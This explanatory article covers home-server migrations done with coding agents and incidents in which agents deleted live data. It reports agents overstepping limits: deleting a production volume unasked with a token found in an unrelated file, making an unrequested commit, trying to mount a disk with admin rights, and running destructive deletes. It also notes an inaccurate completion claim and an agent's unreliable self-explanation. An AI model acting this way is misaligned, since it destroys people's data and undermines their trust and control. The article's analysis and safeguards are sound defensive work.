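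### Improvised commands and tested scripts

mgranda's agent had to work out its commands as it went along, but the lab's agent starts with what the group learned from earlier failures. CEMRG's *Setting up a new lab workstation* lists several from May 2026. On the lab's newest Nvidia cards, one type of driver loads without complaint, and then the standard status command reports that there are no cards. An improvising agent might spend an hour on that. The lab's script recognises the cards and won't install that driver.

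Script 40 also has to run before script 30, because the container set-up needs a tool that the graphics script installs. The prompt gives the order explicitly because an agent that followed the numbers would get it wrong. If a run stops halfway, the person can run any script again without destroying finished work. A final script compares the machine with the configuration file and returns an error if anything differs.

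Prepared scripts can still contain gaps. The storage script won't wipe a disk if its "existing mount" contains files. Read literally, this protects only disks that are already mounted, meaning the operating system has opened them for use. An old data disk in a freshly installed machine may not be mounted, so it is important that a person confirms the wipe first. The rules about stopping are also only text in a prompt. CEMRG warns that Claude may still propose scripts from outside the runbook, and tells users to treat these as a red flag.

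Scripts also work only for the setups they were written for. These assume Ubuntu 24.04, a separate system disk and empty data disks, and they don't help someone who wants a rented server on a private network. For a first attempt at an unfamiliar job, the agent can reasonably improvise on a disposable VM and save the commands that worked as a script. The owner can then have it rent a second, empty server and run the script there from start to finish. This costs very little at $0.29 an hour and would expose any step that worked only because of something the agent had done by hand on the first server.

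## Building and moving home servers under different degrees of supervision

mgranda's cloud server was empty when the agent began, so a failed attempt would have cost little. A home server that has run for years is harder to replace because it holds photos, passwords and many small adjustments that nobody wrote down. Hobbyists call such a machine, or a small group of them, a homelab. Three owners have described moving one with a coding agent. All three ended with a working server, but they supervised the agent very differently.

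### Three owners and their servers

In *Migrating my Home Server with Claude Code* (2026), Fabio Akita, a programmer who blogs as akitaonrails, describes replacing a small Intel computer that he had been patching together for two years. Its containers kept their data in unrelated folders, and he expected that rebuilding from memory after a disk failure would take days. He picked the new computer and its operating system, openSUSE MicroOS. Claude Code wrote configuration files and backup scripts, set up the firewall and diagnosed faults. Akita writes that he reviewed every step.

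Jiaji Zhou let his agent, Codex, work with less supervision. *Rebuild my homelab, make no mistakes* describes his single overloaded server, which stored his files and ran his media library, home automation and GitLab, a program for hosting code. An agent setting up better backups had found that two of the server's disks were failing. Zhou and Codex wrote a plan for the move and tested its risky steps. He then told Codex to carry on until it finished or needed him.

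In *Using OpenCode as a SysAdmin*, pserey describes a smaller job. He had a few services on Arch Linux and wanted to replace Arch with Proxmox, an operating system for running VMs. OpenCode is a terminal-based coding agent, much like Claude Code.

| | Akita | Zhou | pserey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from | An Intel NUC with Ubuntu | One server for storage and services | Arch Linux |
| Moved to | One larger computer with MicroOS | A storage server and two small computers | Proxmox |
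| Services | 49 containers at the end, including Plex, Gitea, Immich and Grafana | GitLab, home automation, an ebook server, private DNS and others | Vaultwarden, Immich and others |
| Agent's part | Wrote configuration, diagnosed faults | Copied data, installed Ubuntu, moved services | Documented the server, wrote the plan, ran part of it |
| Owner's part | Chose the design, reviewed every step | Approved the plan and risky steps, typed passwords | In the end, ran every command |
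| Time | No total | About 17 hours for data, 2 hours of agent time for services | No total |

The two hours in Zhou's column are Codex's own count of its working time. He says the move took longer in total because the agent sometimes had to wait for him to make a decision.

### Finding everything that has to move

A migration starts with an inventory of what the old machine runs, where each program keeps its data and which programs depend on others. pserey's agent drew one up in minutes, using commands that list disks, network addresses and running services. It wrote the results into Markdown files, which a new session used to plan the move.

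A list of running programs can still miss data. Replacing a container deletes the files inside it, so anything worth keeping has to be stored outside. Docker, the program that runs the containers, can store it in an ordinary folder that the owner chooses or in a "named volume", which Docker keeps in its own directory. Akita's backup covered the folders but not the named volumes, so when he started Grafana, which graphs the server's load, on the new machine, all his dashboards were missing. He fixed this by packing up the volume on the old server and unpacking it on the new one, which works only while the old server still exists.

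### Copying the data

Zhou had the agent copy his files instead of moving the drives, so he could go back if something went wrong. The agent tried a small batch first. Copying through a shared network folder ran at only 7 to 52 MB/s. The agent then tried rsync, a standard copying program, over SSH, but the new storage server had a modified version of rsync that rejected the connection. The manufacturer's rsync service worked, but someone had to switch it on in a control panel. The agent had no way of knowing this, so Zhou had to step in. He writes that the agent would otherwise have kept trying and used up a lot of tokens.

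Without a hint, the agent then noticed that the old server was sending the files over the slower of its two network connections. It asked permission to change the route, and the speed rose to 150–190 MB/s. The increase is consistent with the agent's diagnosis, since the slower connection can carry at most 125 MB/s. Zhou doesn't give the total size, but 17 hours at the new speed comes to roughly 9 to 12 TB. The shared folder would have needed more than two days to transfer that much, even at its fastest.

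The transfers could survive a lost SSH connection, and a supervising script retried failed transfers up to three times. At the end, a dry run found no files left to transfer. Zhou concludes that the two sides matched byte for byte, but by default rsync compares only the size and modification time of each file. It compares the contents only with its checksum option, and he doesn't say whether the agent used it. The slower check would have been worth the extra hours because two disks on the old server were failing.

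Databases need different treatment because a program may change one part of a database while another part is being copied. Following his plan, pserey exported the databases first, and he says this let him restore the services without corruption. Zhou's agent stopped each service before backing it up.

### Paths and permissions

Akita lists 14 problems from his move. Many arose because the files were in place but the programs could not find or use them.

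Permissions caused more trouble. Linux records a file's owner as a number, and Akita avoided one common error by giving his new account the same number as his account on the storage server. SELinux was harder to deal with. This Linux kernel security system labels files and programs and blocks combinations that its policy does not allow. It is on by default in MicroOS, where it stopped containers from writing to their own data folders. Docker can relabel a folder if `:Z` follows its path in the configuration. In Akita's experience, this broke SQLite databases, and on network storage it did nothing and gave no error. He warns that Claude does not take the SQLite problem into account unless the user mentions it.

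Akita blames SELinux for 90% of the bugs, but it accounts for only 4 of the 14 problems on his list. Perhaps he counts every affected container separately. He got the containers working by switching off SELinux's label checks for each one, which also removed a layer of protection if an intruder takes one over. He accepts this on a home server. An agent told only to make the errors stop could easily choose the same fix and never mention the lost protection.

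The path errors were less obvious. Radarr and Sonarr, which manage films and television series, started normally but showed the screen for a new installation, because the configuration pointed to the parent of the correct folder. Plex, the media server, could not find any films because it stores full file paths in its database and the new configuration had changed `/media` to `/data`. Akita says Claude will invent "better" folder layouts that break Plex in this way. He would now tell it to read the original configuration first and change only addresses, paths and container names.

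Grafana, Radarr and Plex would all have passed a check that every container was running. To catch these faults, an agent has to compare the new server's contents with the old one's, for example the number of films or the names of the dashboards.

### Starting services in order and switching over

Services also have to start in the right order. Network storage must be available before the programs that keep files on it start, and a database must be ready before the application that queries it starts. If a program starts too early, it may find an empty folder and behave as if it were newly installed.

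Zhou's agent moved one service at a time. It stopped the old copy, backed it up with checksums, restored it on the new computer and tested it on the home network. It left the old copy off, with its data intact. A fault in Pi-hole, which looks up internet addresses for the household, still got through. Docker reported Pi-hole as healthy, but lookups occasionally failed. The agent traced this to a synchronisation program that sometimes stopped Pi-hole's main process. A single test after the move could easily have missed the fault, which is a reason to keep the old copy for a few weeks.

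Zhou and Akita both use Cloudflare Tunnel to let outside visitors reach their home servers. A program at home opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, which sends requests for the owner's web addresses back through that connection. Zhou ran an old and a new tunnel side by side and moved one address at a time, so he could reverse each change separately. Akita copied the tunnel's credentials to the new server and updated the local addresses in the tunnel's settings. He calls this the easiest part of the move, but it moves every address at once, so a mistake could affect all of them.

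Going back also gets harder as time passes. Once people save new photos or passwords on the new server, the old copy lacks them.

*How I Completed My Home Server Hardware Selection and Migration* describes the least supervised of these moves, in which the owner, QuoLu, gave up the old server almost at once. QuoLu gave Claude SSH access to the old and new computers and told it to move everything except the data drive, which would go into the new machine. The job also involved a new operating system and a switch from Podman to Docker, both programs for running containers. It took less than a day. When some containers failed because of settings written for Podman and paths from the old system, QuoLu told the agent, "Find it and fix it." The agent read the logs, fixed the faults and ran its own checks.

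The plan included a backup. But without its data drive, the old server could no longer run beside the new one for comparison, so QuoLu's evidence that everything had arrived came largely from the agent that moved it.

### Commands that hide behind SSH

pserey's agent also logged in over SSH, and he noticed a weakness in this. If a scaffold recognises commands by their first word, a command that lists a server's disks and one that erases them look the same, since both begin with `ssh`.

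While inspecting a disk, the agent decided it needed administrator rights to mount it. pserey stopped it and told it not to change anything on the server. Later, while he was watching the migration's output, the agent committed its documentation changes to git without being asked. He interrupted it before it could push them to the remote repository.

The unrequested commit was mostly harmless, because one command undoes it. The disk was more serious, since using a failing disk can make its files harder to recover. But the commit, not the disk, led pserey to change how he worked, because it had happened before he could react. From then on the agent proposed commands, and he read them, ran them and pasted the output back.

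He calls this "infinitely more secure." It stops the agent from acting alone, but someone who doesn't understand a command can paste it as easily as approve it. pserey also plans to give a future agent read-only access, which would limit the agent even when he isn't paying attention. Zhou's progress reports, which came every two hours, used similar access through a read-only SSH key.

### Notes for an agent that forgets

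A migration can take days and many sessions, and each Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversations. To carry knowledge over, Claude Code loads both `CLAUDE.md`, a text file of instructions from the user, and a set of notes that Claude writes for itself at the start of every session. Without them, the agent might put `:Z` back into a configuration file a day after removing it.

Martin Alderson, who maintains servers with Claude Code, keeps a separate folder with its own `CLAUDE.md` for each group of tasks. The file describes the servers, how to connect to them, common jobs and known faults, but the folder contains no passwords. After a session, he asks the agent to add what it did, how to verify it and anything that went wrong. He wants the result to be "a combination of a playbook and an incident log." An entry on backups, for instance, gives the schedule, a command that checks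 the latest backup, the steps for restoring it and a version problem with the storage provider.

Alderson first kept these notes with his application's code, but the agent then often tried to connect to production servers while debugging something that didn't require it.

Markdown files also work across different agents. In *Homelab Overhaul Series*, geoff2 (2026) used Gemini CLI and Codex on one migration, which included updating 31 DNS records, and kept the context in a single file.

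Notes go out of date, though. In pserey's files, the entry for an external drive reads "Currently NOT mounted", which becomes false once someone mounts the drive. Zhou has the agent write a fresh plan after the tests instead of editing the draft, because he found that edited plans keep old assumptions. Alderson's habit of recording the command that checks a fact is probably the best protection, since the agent can rerun the command.

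*Building a NAS With AI* (Refactored Road, 2026) describes setting up two storage servers with Claude Code. The second server receives a copy of the first every six hours. Claude suggested making the second server's datasets read-only, but the author rejected this, saying that the setting would also block incoming copies and leave the backup out of date without warning.

That explanation is probably mistaken. The servers use the ZFS file system, whose read-only property stops programs from changing files but does not normally block replication. TrueNAS, the operating system on both machines, has an option to set this property on the receiving side. One trial copy would have shown whether the explanation was right, but the author does not report making one. The supposed bug was added to the record of mistakes that Claude keeps between conversations, so the agent will probably keep avoiding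 a sensible setting.

Studies have tested such files on programming tasks, with discouraging results. Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that the files did not generally raise the share of tasks that agents completed and increased costs by over 20% on average. Agents followed the instructions in the files, but overviews of the project did not help. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs and ruled out an effect larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. Khatri attributes the agents' failures to a lack of programming skill rather than missing facts about the project.

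Akita's problems look different because most of them came from a missing fact. He lists the instructions he would give at the start of another migration and estimates that they would have prevented 80% of the trouble. They cover roughly 10 of his 14 problems. Notes may therefore help more with servers than with code, but nobody seems to have tested this by running the same migration with and without them. Gloaguen's result suggests that a short list of rules and known faults is more useful than a full description of the machine, which an agent can regenerate in minutes.

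### Configuration as text

An agent can learn from notes how a machine works, but a person or an agent still has to repeat the work. A configuration file can automate part of it. Docker Compose files, which Akita, Zhou and pserey all used, list each container with its software, folders and network settings, and Docker creates the containers from the list. Ansible can automate more of the setup. It reads text files that describe the desired state of a computer, such as its packages and users, and makes the necessary changes. A well-written file is idempotent, meaning that a second run changes nothing.

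Zhou managed his local machines with Ansible and his new Cloudflare settings with OpenTofu, which does a similar job for cloud accounts. After the Pi-hole fault, he put Pi-hole and the synchronisation program under Ansible so they would no longer interfere with each other.

By July, Akita had adopted this method too. In *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026), he writes that a command typed once by hand is "knowledge that evaporates." Instead of asking an agent to install a program, he now asks it to write an Ansible recipe that does so, run the recipe, check the result and fix it until it works. Agents wrote most of the recipes for two container environments on his desktop computer, and he says he could recreate each one with a single command. He had also switched off permission prompts two months earlier, and relied on snapshots and backups that survive a deletion.

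The method is older than coding agents. In *When you name your home automation project after gods, you'd better deliver*, a discussion on the openHAB home-automation forum, the owner of a 12-year-old homelab says they use Ansible to configure everything except a laptop, so that they don't have to remember anything.

The text files don't capture everything on the machine. The photos and databases still need backups, and passwords should be kept out of the files. The graphics memory on Akita's server depends on a firmware setting that someone has to change before the operating system starts. His instructions also download the newest release of one tool, so a later rebuild could produce a slightly different server. A trial run on an empty machine would expose such gaps, but neither Akita nor Zhou reports doing one.

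### What the owners had to know

k4therin2 tells hobbyists that "You don't need to be an expert." k4therin2, in *Claude Code Off the Laptop*, describes turning an old gaming PC into a server. Claude shrank the Windows partition over SSH, gave step-by-step instructions for installing Ubuntu by hand and then set up Docker, networking and security. According to k4therin2, this took less than 20 minutes, which is very fast for a job that includes an operating system, and is best read as an impression. There were also no old services to move. Docker later filled the disk because nobody had arranged for it to delete old files, and k4therin2 had to reset it manually.

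Jordan Fulghum's much-discussed post on the same subject has an equally optimistic title, *CLI agents make self-hosting on a home server easier and fun*.

k4therin2 had installed Linux beside Windows many times and is writing for people who have tried something similar, so even this account does not quite say that a complete beginner could do it. Akita knew far more. His blog has ten earlier posts on home servers and storage, going back to 2021, including guides to Grafana and Cloudflare Tunnel. In 2025 he spent hours correcting file ownership across terabytes of data, so he already understood the numbering problem that he avoided in 2026. Zhou knew about the switch in his storage server's control panel and knew to keep the old copies of his services until the new ones worked.

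QuoLu's case is the best evidence for the optimists. QuoLu, an experienced PC builder who admits to knowing little about low-power servers, gave the agent almost no technical help and ended up with working applications. It probably helped that QuoLu had made the applications with Claude and would notice if one broke. Someone in this position can tell whether a page opens but may not think to ask whether the backup included the database.

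An owner can now leave much of the syntax to the agent, but will find it harder to manage without knowing what was on the old machine, where the irreplaceable data is and how each service should behave. Even experts need to test their setups, as Refactored Road's read-only setting shows. The same author blames part of a 75-minute outage on advice from Claude that suited older, FreeBSD-based versions of TrueNAS but not the Linux-based version on the new servers.

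Owners can also forget how their servers are set up. In a Hacker News discussion of Fulghum's post, a commenter called piqufoh wrote that when an agent does the work, "I forget what has been set up" much faster. The commenter could no longer remember the rules for adding and removing disks, and had to write many clear notes. Forgetting matters most when something breaks months later, whether or not an agent is still monitoring the services.

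### Who writes about their home server

All of these owners ended up with a server they were happy to write about. Some people whose agents destroyed data also publish, because the loss is worth writing about. Someone who spent a weekend on configuration errors and then went back to the old machine has much less reason to write a post. Nobody knows how many such attempts there were, so a success rate can't be calculated from even a long list of successful moves.

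The people who publish these accounts are also unusual because they keep technical blogs, enjoy this kind of work and often knew the answer when the agent got stuck. Somebody who had to search for that control-panel switch might need much longer than the 17 hours in Zhou's account or QuoLu's single day.

These authors' reports of faults are more dependable than their reports of success, because they had no obvious reason to invent faults and some of the same faults appear in more than one account. Akita and QuoLu used different systems and supervised their agents very differently, yet both had containers that failed because a path from the old machine was wrong on the new one.

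## Agents that deleted databases and files

Zhou kept the old copies of his services intact, so he would mostly have lost time if the move had failed. PocketOS had no copy as recent when a coding agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026. The small company makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

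About 30 hours later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both Cursor and the database's host, Railway, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how well Railway protected its customers, but their accounts of the deletion largely match.

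### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that some login details didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a disk on which Railway stores a service's data.

The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request with the token and the volume's ID. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the production data that PocketOS's customers were using, along with its backups.

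Crane contacted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars from rental firms that could no longer see who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Some press accounts changed the story. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was doing "routine infrastructure optimisation" and misread a command to clean up unused resources. Crane's post mentions no such command, and Railway says nobody told the agent to delete a database. The difference matters because clearer wording might keep an agent from misreading a command, but it is hard to write an instruction that rules out every repair an agent might try.

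### Five links in the chain

Several things had to go wrong together, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

| Link | What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested action | The agent deleted a volume to fix a login problem | Crane and Railway |
| Guess about scope | The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | Only the agent, when Crane questioned it afterwards |
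| Token | A token for managing domains could delete production data | Crane and Railway |
| No confirmation | Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume at once | Crane and Railway |
| Backups | The customer's backups disappeared with the volume | Crane; Railway says that other copies survived |

Crane writes that a Railway token can't be limited to one environment or one type of operation. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one limited to a single environment within a project. He admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway seems to be right about environments, but none of the stored tokens on its list is limited to an operation such as editing domains. If Crane's domains belonged to the live site, as seems likely, even the narrowest token that could edit them might have been able to delete the live volume.

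The deletion was documented behaviour, although Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible." In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that a customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions in the dashboard, the website where people manage their services by hand.

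A confirmation step in the API might not have prevented the deletion, because an agent that can send a deletion request can usually confirm it too. Crane therefore calls for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, so customers can now undo them.

The delay works even if the agent never reconsiders the deletion, but somebody has to notice the loss within 48 hours. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. In an office that closed for the weekend, the delay would have ended before anyone returned.

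A delay can also confuse whoever checks on the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon told Railway that its delete commands had no effect, and had kept repeating them because the volume was still listed. The volume was still listed because it was in the 48-hour window. An agent could easily make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

Railway also recommends that agents connect through its MCP server (MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside services), which offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" when connected this way. This is probably safer, but it doesn't stop an agent that finds an old token on the disk from calling the API directly, as this one did.

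### What Railway restored

Abdelwahab reported that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer was back "with all their data." Tom's Hardware and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also report the recovery. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs treats the latest three months of data as permanently lost. That was a reasonable reading of Crane's post, which Crane wrote while Railway was still investigating.

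The agent's request removed the customer's own backups from view, but Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. Railway now delays the deletion of customers' backups too.

Railway says all the data was recovered, but Crane posted too early to confirm this. The rental firms had started working from the old backup before the recovery, so somebody presumably had to combine the weekend's new records with the recovered ones.

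Customers would be unwise to count on a recovery like this. The employee in the April thread told the other customer that the deletion was permanent and did not offer a disaster backup. Railway didn't explain the difference in its post. The other customer's volume may really have been unrecoverable, or Crane's very public complaint may have helped.

### The agent's written "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons, and it replied with a long apology. It wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," and said it had guessed instead of verifying. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record", and many headlines called it a confession.

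The model's apology is weak evidence of why it issued the command. When Crane asked his question, the scaffold added it to the transcript, and the model generated a likely answer from that transcript. The transcript contained the rules, the command and an unhappy user's request for an explanation, but no record of the calculations inside the model that had led to the command. The model cannot go back and inspect those calculations. An apology for guessing is a likely reply to such a transcript, whether or not the model had done anything like guessing.

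Some of the text can still be useful because readers can compare it with other records. The logs contain the request to delete the volume, and the instructions contain the rules. Crane says the quoted rules match those that Cursor and his company had written. But the only evidence that the agent believed the deletion would affect only staging is its own statement. For this reason, The Verge advises readers to be skeptical of the details.

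The agent admits to more than it did in parts of the apology. The rule it quotes prohibits destructive commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user asks for them, as with a forced push. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent didn't break the rule as written, though a sensible reader would extend it to volumes.

Willison quotes a more useful explanation from December 2025, after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. Claude pointed to the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` in the log and explained that `~/` stands for the user's entire home directory. Anyone who knows the shell can confirm that this command would do the damage. Claude also said that the agent had included `~/` "accidentally", but nobody can confirm that from the log.

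An investigator could look for the cause of the PocketOS deletion by restoring the transcript to the moment before it and running the agent many times on a disposable copy. They could change one thing at a time, such as removing the token or giving the volume a name that included "production". Comparing how often the runs ended in a deletion would show which changes mattered. Crane doesn't report such a test, and a small company in an emergency could hardly be expected to run one.

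### A live database used as scratch space

According to the AI Incident Database, Claude Opus 5 deleted the live database of a Reddit user's personal web project on 28 July 2026. The deletion required neither a stray token nor an obviously destructive command. The AI Incident Database lists the parties as "alleged". The Russian security site SecurityLab.ru has the most detailed retelling of the user's post.

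The developer was reworking some pages that compared software tools. They connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair problems in the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a program that manages this structure through migrations, which are small files that each describe one change, such as adding a table.

To work out what structure a folder of migrations would produce, Prisma replays them in a spare database called the shadow database, which it empties first. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing two structures, and gave the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

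The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its user records and reviews, nearly 130 entries about tools and 21 saved comparisons. Two tables were not recreated even as empty tables, because they were missing from the outdated migrations folder. Within minutes, the agent told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page says that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, and SecurityLab.ru credits backups and copies of the data elsewhere.

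The mistake was easy to miss. `diff` sounds like a read-only command, and a filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" would not have blocked it. To catch it, even a developer approving every command would have had to know what Prisma does to a shadow database and recognise the address.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announced two days after the incident that Prisma 8 would have no shadow database and no reset command. Madden argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than agents. That is a generous position for a company whose tool was involved, though the post also promotes its new version. The change removes this particular way of losing data, but an agent with full rights to a live database can still delete its tables with ordinary database commands.

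Users of other companies' models have reported similar losses. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity says Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a Supabase database while trying to fix an administrator's login. The agent attributed the loss to an attempted password reset, but resetting a password does not normally delete tables, so the actual cause remains unknown.

It is unclear from these reports how often agents wipe databases. AI agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026), so a handful of complaints could come from a very small share of those databases.

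### 48,218 files behind 614 junctions

In September 2026, a Windows user reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the story on 25 September, using the word "allegedly". The Reddit post was already gone by then. The details below come from articles about the post, and readers can no longer check them against the original.

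The developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs on software that analysed historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten jobs went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to replace an old test environment, called the mirror, with a new one, so it started deleting the old one.

The mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows file system entry that looks like a folder but points to another folder on the same computer. If `mirror\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`, a program that opens the first sees the files in the second. Developers use junctions to avoid copying large amounts of data, which is probably why this mirror had so many.

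A recursive delete removes a folder and everything below it. A simple version works like this:

1. List everything in the folder.
2. Delete each file in the list.
3. Enter each subfolder and start again at step 1.
4. Remove the folder once it is empty.

Step 3 is dangerous if the script treats a junction as an ordinary subfolder, because it then enters `mirror\prices` and deletes files that are actually stored in `live\prices`. Removing the junction without entering it is safe because that deletes only the pointer.

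The agent had apparently tried to prevent this. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the agent wrote its own Python script, which was supposed not to follow symbolic links. Like junctions, symbolic links point to other places, but Windows records them as a different type, and Python's usual test for a symbolic link returns false for a junction. Python has had a separate test for junctions since version 3.12. Its standard function for deleting a folder tree, `shutil.rmtree`, has handled junctions safely since version 3.8, so the agent would probably have done better to use that.

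The script removed 55,550 files, or more than 500 a second. Nobody could have read a warning and stopped it in time to save most of them. The agent then told the developer, "stop and read this. I broke something." Unlike the false claim of completion in Willison's DeepSeek run, this message was prompt and accurate, and it gave the developer a chance to stop using the disk.

The script had also deleted the folders in which git keeps a project's history. Git's index, a list of the files it tracks, survived with 7,221 paths, but the contents were gone. Many people on Reddit told the developer that they should have pushed the project to GitHub, which would have kept a copy on another computer. That would have helped, but the 7,221 tracked files were at most 15% of the live files that disappeared. The copy would have missed more than 40,000 others unless the developer had also added them to git.

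DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* says the developer gave no definite information about how many files were recovered. Recovery software may not help much on a modern solid-state drive, because the drive can clear blocks that the operating system has flagged as unused. In a second-hand account of another deletion by Claude Code, The CyberSec Guru says recovery programs could still list the filenames but found only zeros where the data had been.

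Similar reports make the story more plausible but don't confirm it. yurukusa, who distributes a safety add-on for Claude Code, lists an earlier complaint that Claude followed a junction on Windows and deleted a user's entire directory. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user blames Codex for the loss of about 240 GB from drive D. The user had redirected several personal folders from drive C to drive D, but it isn't clear that this caused the loss.

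### A Terraform deletion with the owner watching

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a site for technical courses, was at the keyboard when his agent deleted a production database. He knew the tool involved, Terraform, well. It manages cloud infrastructure, and he says in an interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches it. Fortune blames a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, describes a longer chain of events.

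On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the real servers and databases it manages. Grigorev had left the file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began creating everything again, as if nothing existed. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

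Grigorev then asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old state file to the new laptop and told the agent where it was, so it could compare the two. He did not notice that the agent had replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then said it would use `terraform destroy`, because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the resources one by one. This seemed logical to him, and he let it continue.

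The command would have been reasonable with the state file from earlier that evening, which listed the duplicates, but it ran with the old file, which covered the whole course platform. Terraform deleted the network, the servers, and the database along with its automatic snapshots, which held two and a half years of students' work.

Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

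Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He supervised it and caught its first error, but he relied on the agent's description to judge its plan. That description was accurate about Terraform in general but wrong about what the state file contained by then.

### Checking the real target before deleting

In all four cases, the command reached something other than its intended target, and a short check could have shown the difference.

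| Case | Intended target | What the command reached | A check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A staging volume, by the agent's later account | The production volume and its backups | Look up which services use that volume |
| Opus 5 | A disposable shadow database | The live database | Compare its address with the one the website uses |
| Junctions | 7,332 files in the mirror | 55,550 files | List the real location of every file |
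| Grigorev | A few duplicate resources | The whole course platform | Run `terraform plan -destroy`, which lists everything and deletes nothing |

Before deleting anything, an agent should find out what the target's name refers to on that machine at that moment. Checking the text of a path is not enough. In the junction case, a path such as `mirror\prices\2019.csv` would have passed a rule that allowed deletions only inside `mirror`, even though the file was stored elsewhere. The script has to get the file's real location from the operating system and refuse to delete it if that location is outside `mirror`.

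The shell can also change a name before the delete command receives it. Docker, which sells software for isolating agents, describes a case in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When it later ran `rm -rf ~` to remove the folder, the shell replaced `~` with the path of the user's home directory. Variables, the named placeholders in scripts, carry a similar risk. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes that loss to a collision between variables. Printing the final path before using it would expose such errors.

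After resolving the target, the agent should list what it is about to delete and compare the list with what it expects. The old mirror had 7,332 files of its own, so a list of 55,550 would have been an obvious warning. In an unattended run, a script can do the comparison and stop if the count is too high or anything is outside the approved folder.

The list also has to come from the tool that will do the deleting, immediately before it deletes anything. Grigorev's agent had already identified the duplicates with a different tool, but that list didn't show what Terraform would delete after the state file changed.

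Moving files to a holding folder is often better than deleting them. A mistaken move within the same disk is quick to reverse, and a scheduled job can empty the folder a week later. The script must still move the junctions themselves without entering them.

### A separate credential for deletion

These checks work only if the agent, or a script it wrote, carries them out correctly. A credential that cannot delete anything protects the data even when the agent skips every check. For example, an agent that only edits a website's content can use a database account that can add and change rows but cannot remove tables. With such an account, Prisma could not have dropped the 22 tables.

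The developer in that case had asked the agent to repair the database's structure, which requires stronger permissions. The agent could have made and tested the repairs on a copy, and the developer could then have applied the migration to the live database with a different account.

The stronger credential also has to be stored where the agent can't read it. PocketOS's agent was not using the domain token for its job, but it could read the file that contained it. In practice, an agent can do anything allowed by the keys and passwords it can find on the machine. Before an unattended run, an owner should therefore search the machine for old tokens as well as check the one they mean to supply.

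Deletion protection is a weaker version of the same idea. Grigorev has switched it on in Terraform and AWS, so a single destroy command will now fail. He points out that someone can still turn it off with a command. An agent with his full rights could do that, and might treat the protection as an error to fix.

### Backups that survive the agent

Crane and Grigorev both discovered that their backups could be deleted along with their databases. Crane's were on the same volume as the database. AWS had stored Grigorev's snapshots, but the request that deleted the database also included an instruction to delete them. The developer with the junctions had a git history on the same disk, where the same script could delete it.

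Storing a backup in another country doesn't protect it from an agent that has a key to erase it. One good arrangement is for a second machine to log in to the first with read-only access and copy the data. The first machine then holds no password to the backup for an agent to find. The backup machine must also keep older versions, because otherwise, if an agent empties the database, the next copy will overwrite the full backup with an empty one.

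Grigorev now keeps extra backups in Amazon's S3 storage, outside Terraform's control, with earlier versions saved. This would protect him from a repeat of the same command, but if the storage is in the same AWS account, an agent with full rights to that account could still delete the backups and their old versions. He is considering separate accounts for development and production on his new site, which would protect him better if the agent has credentials for only one of them.

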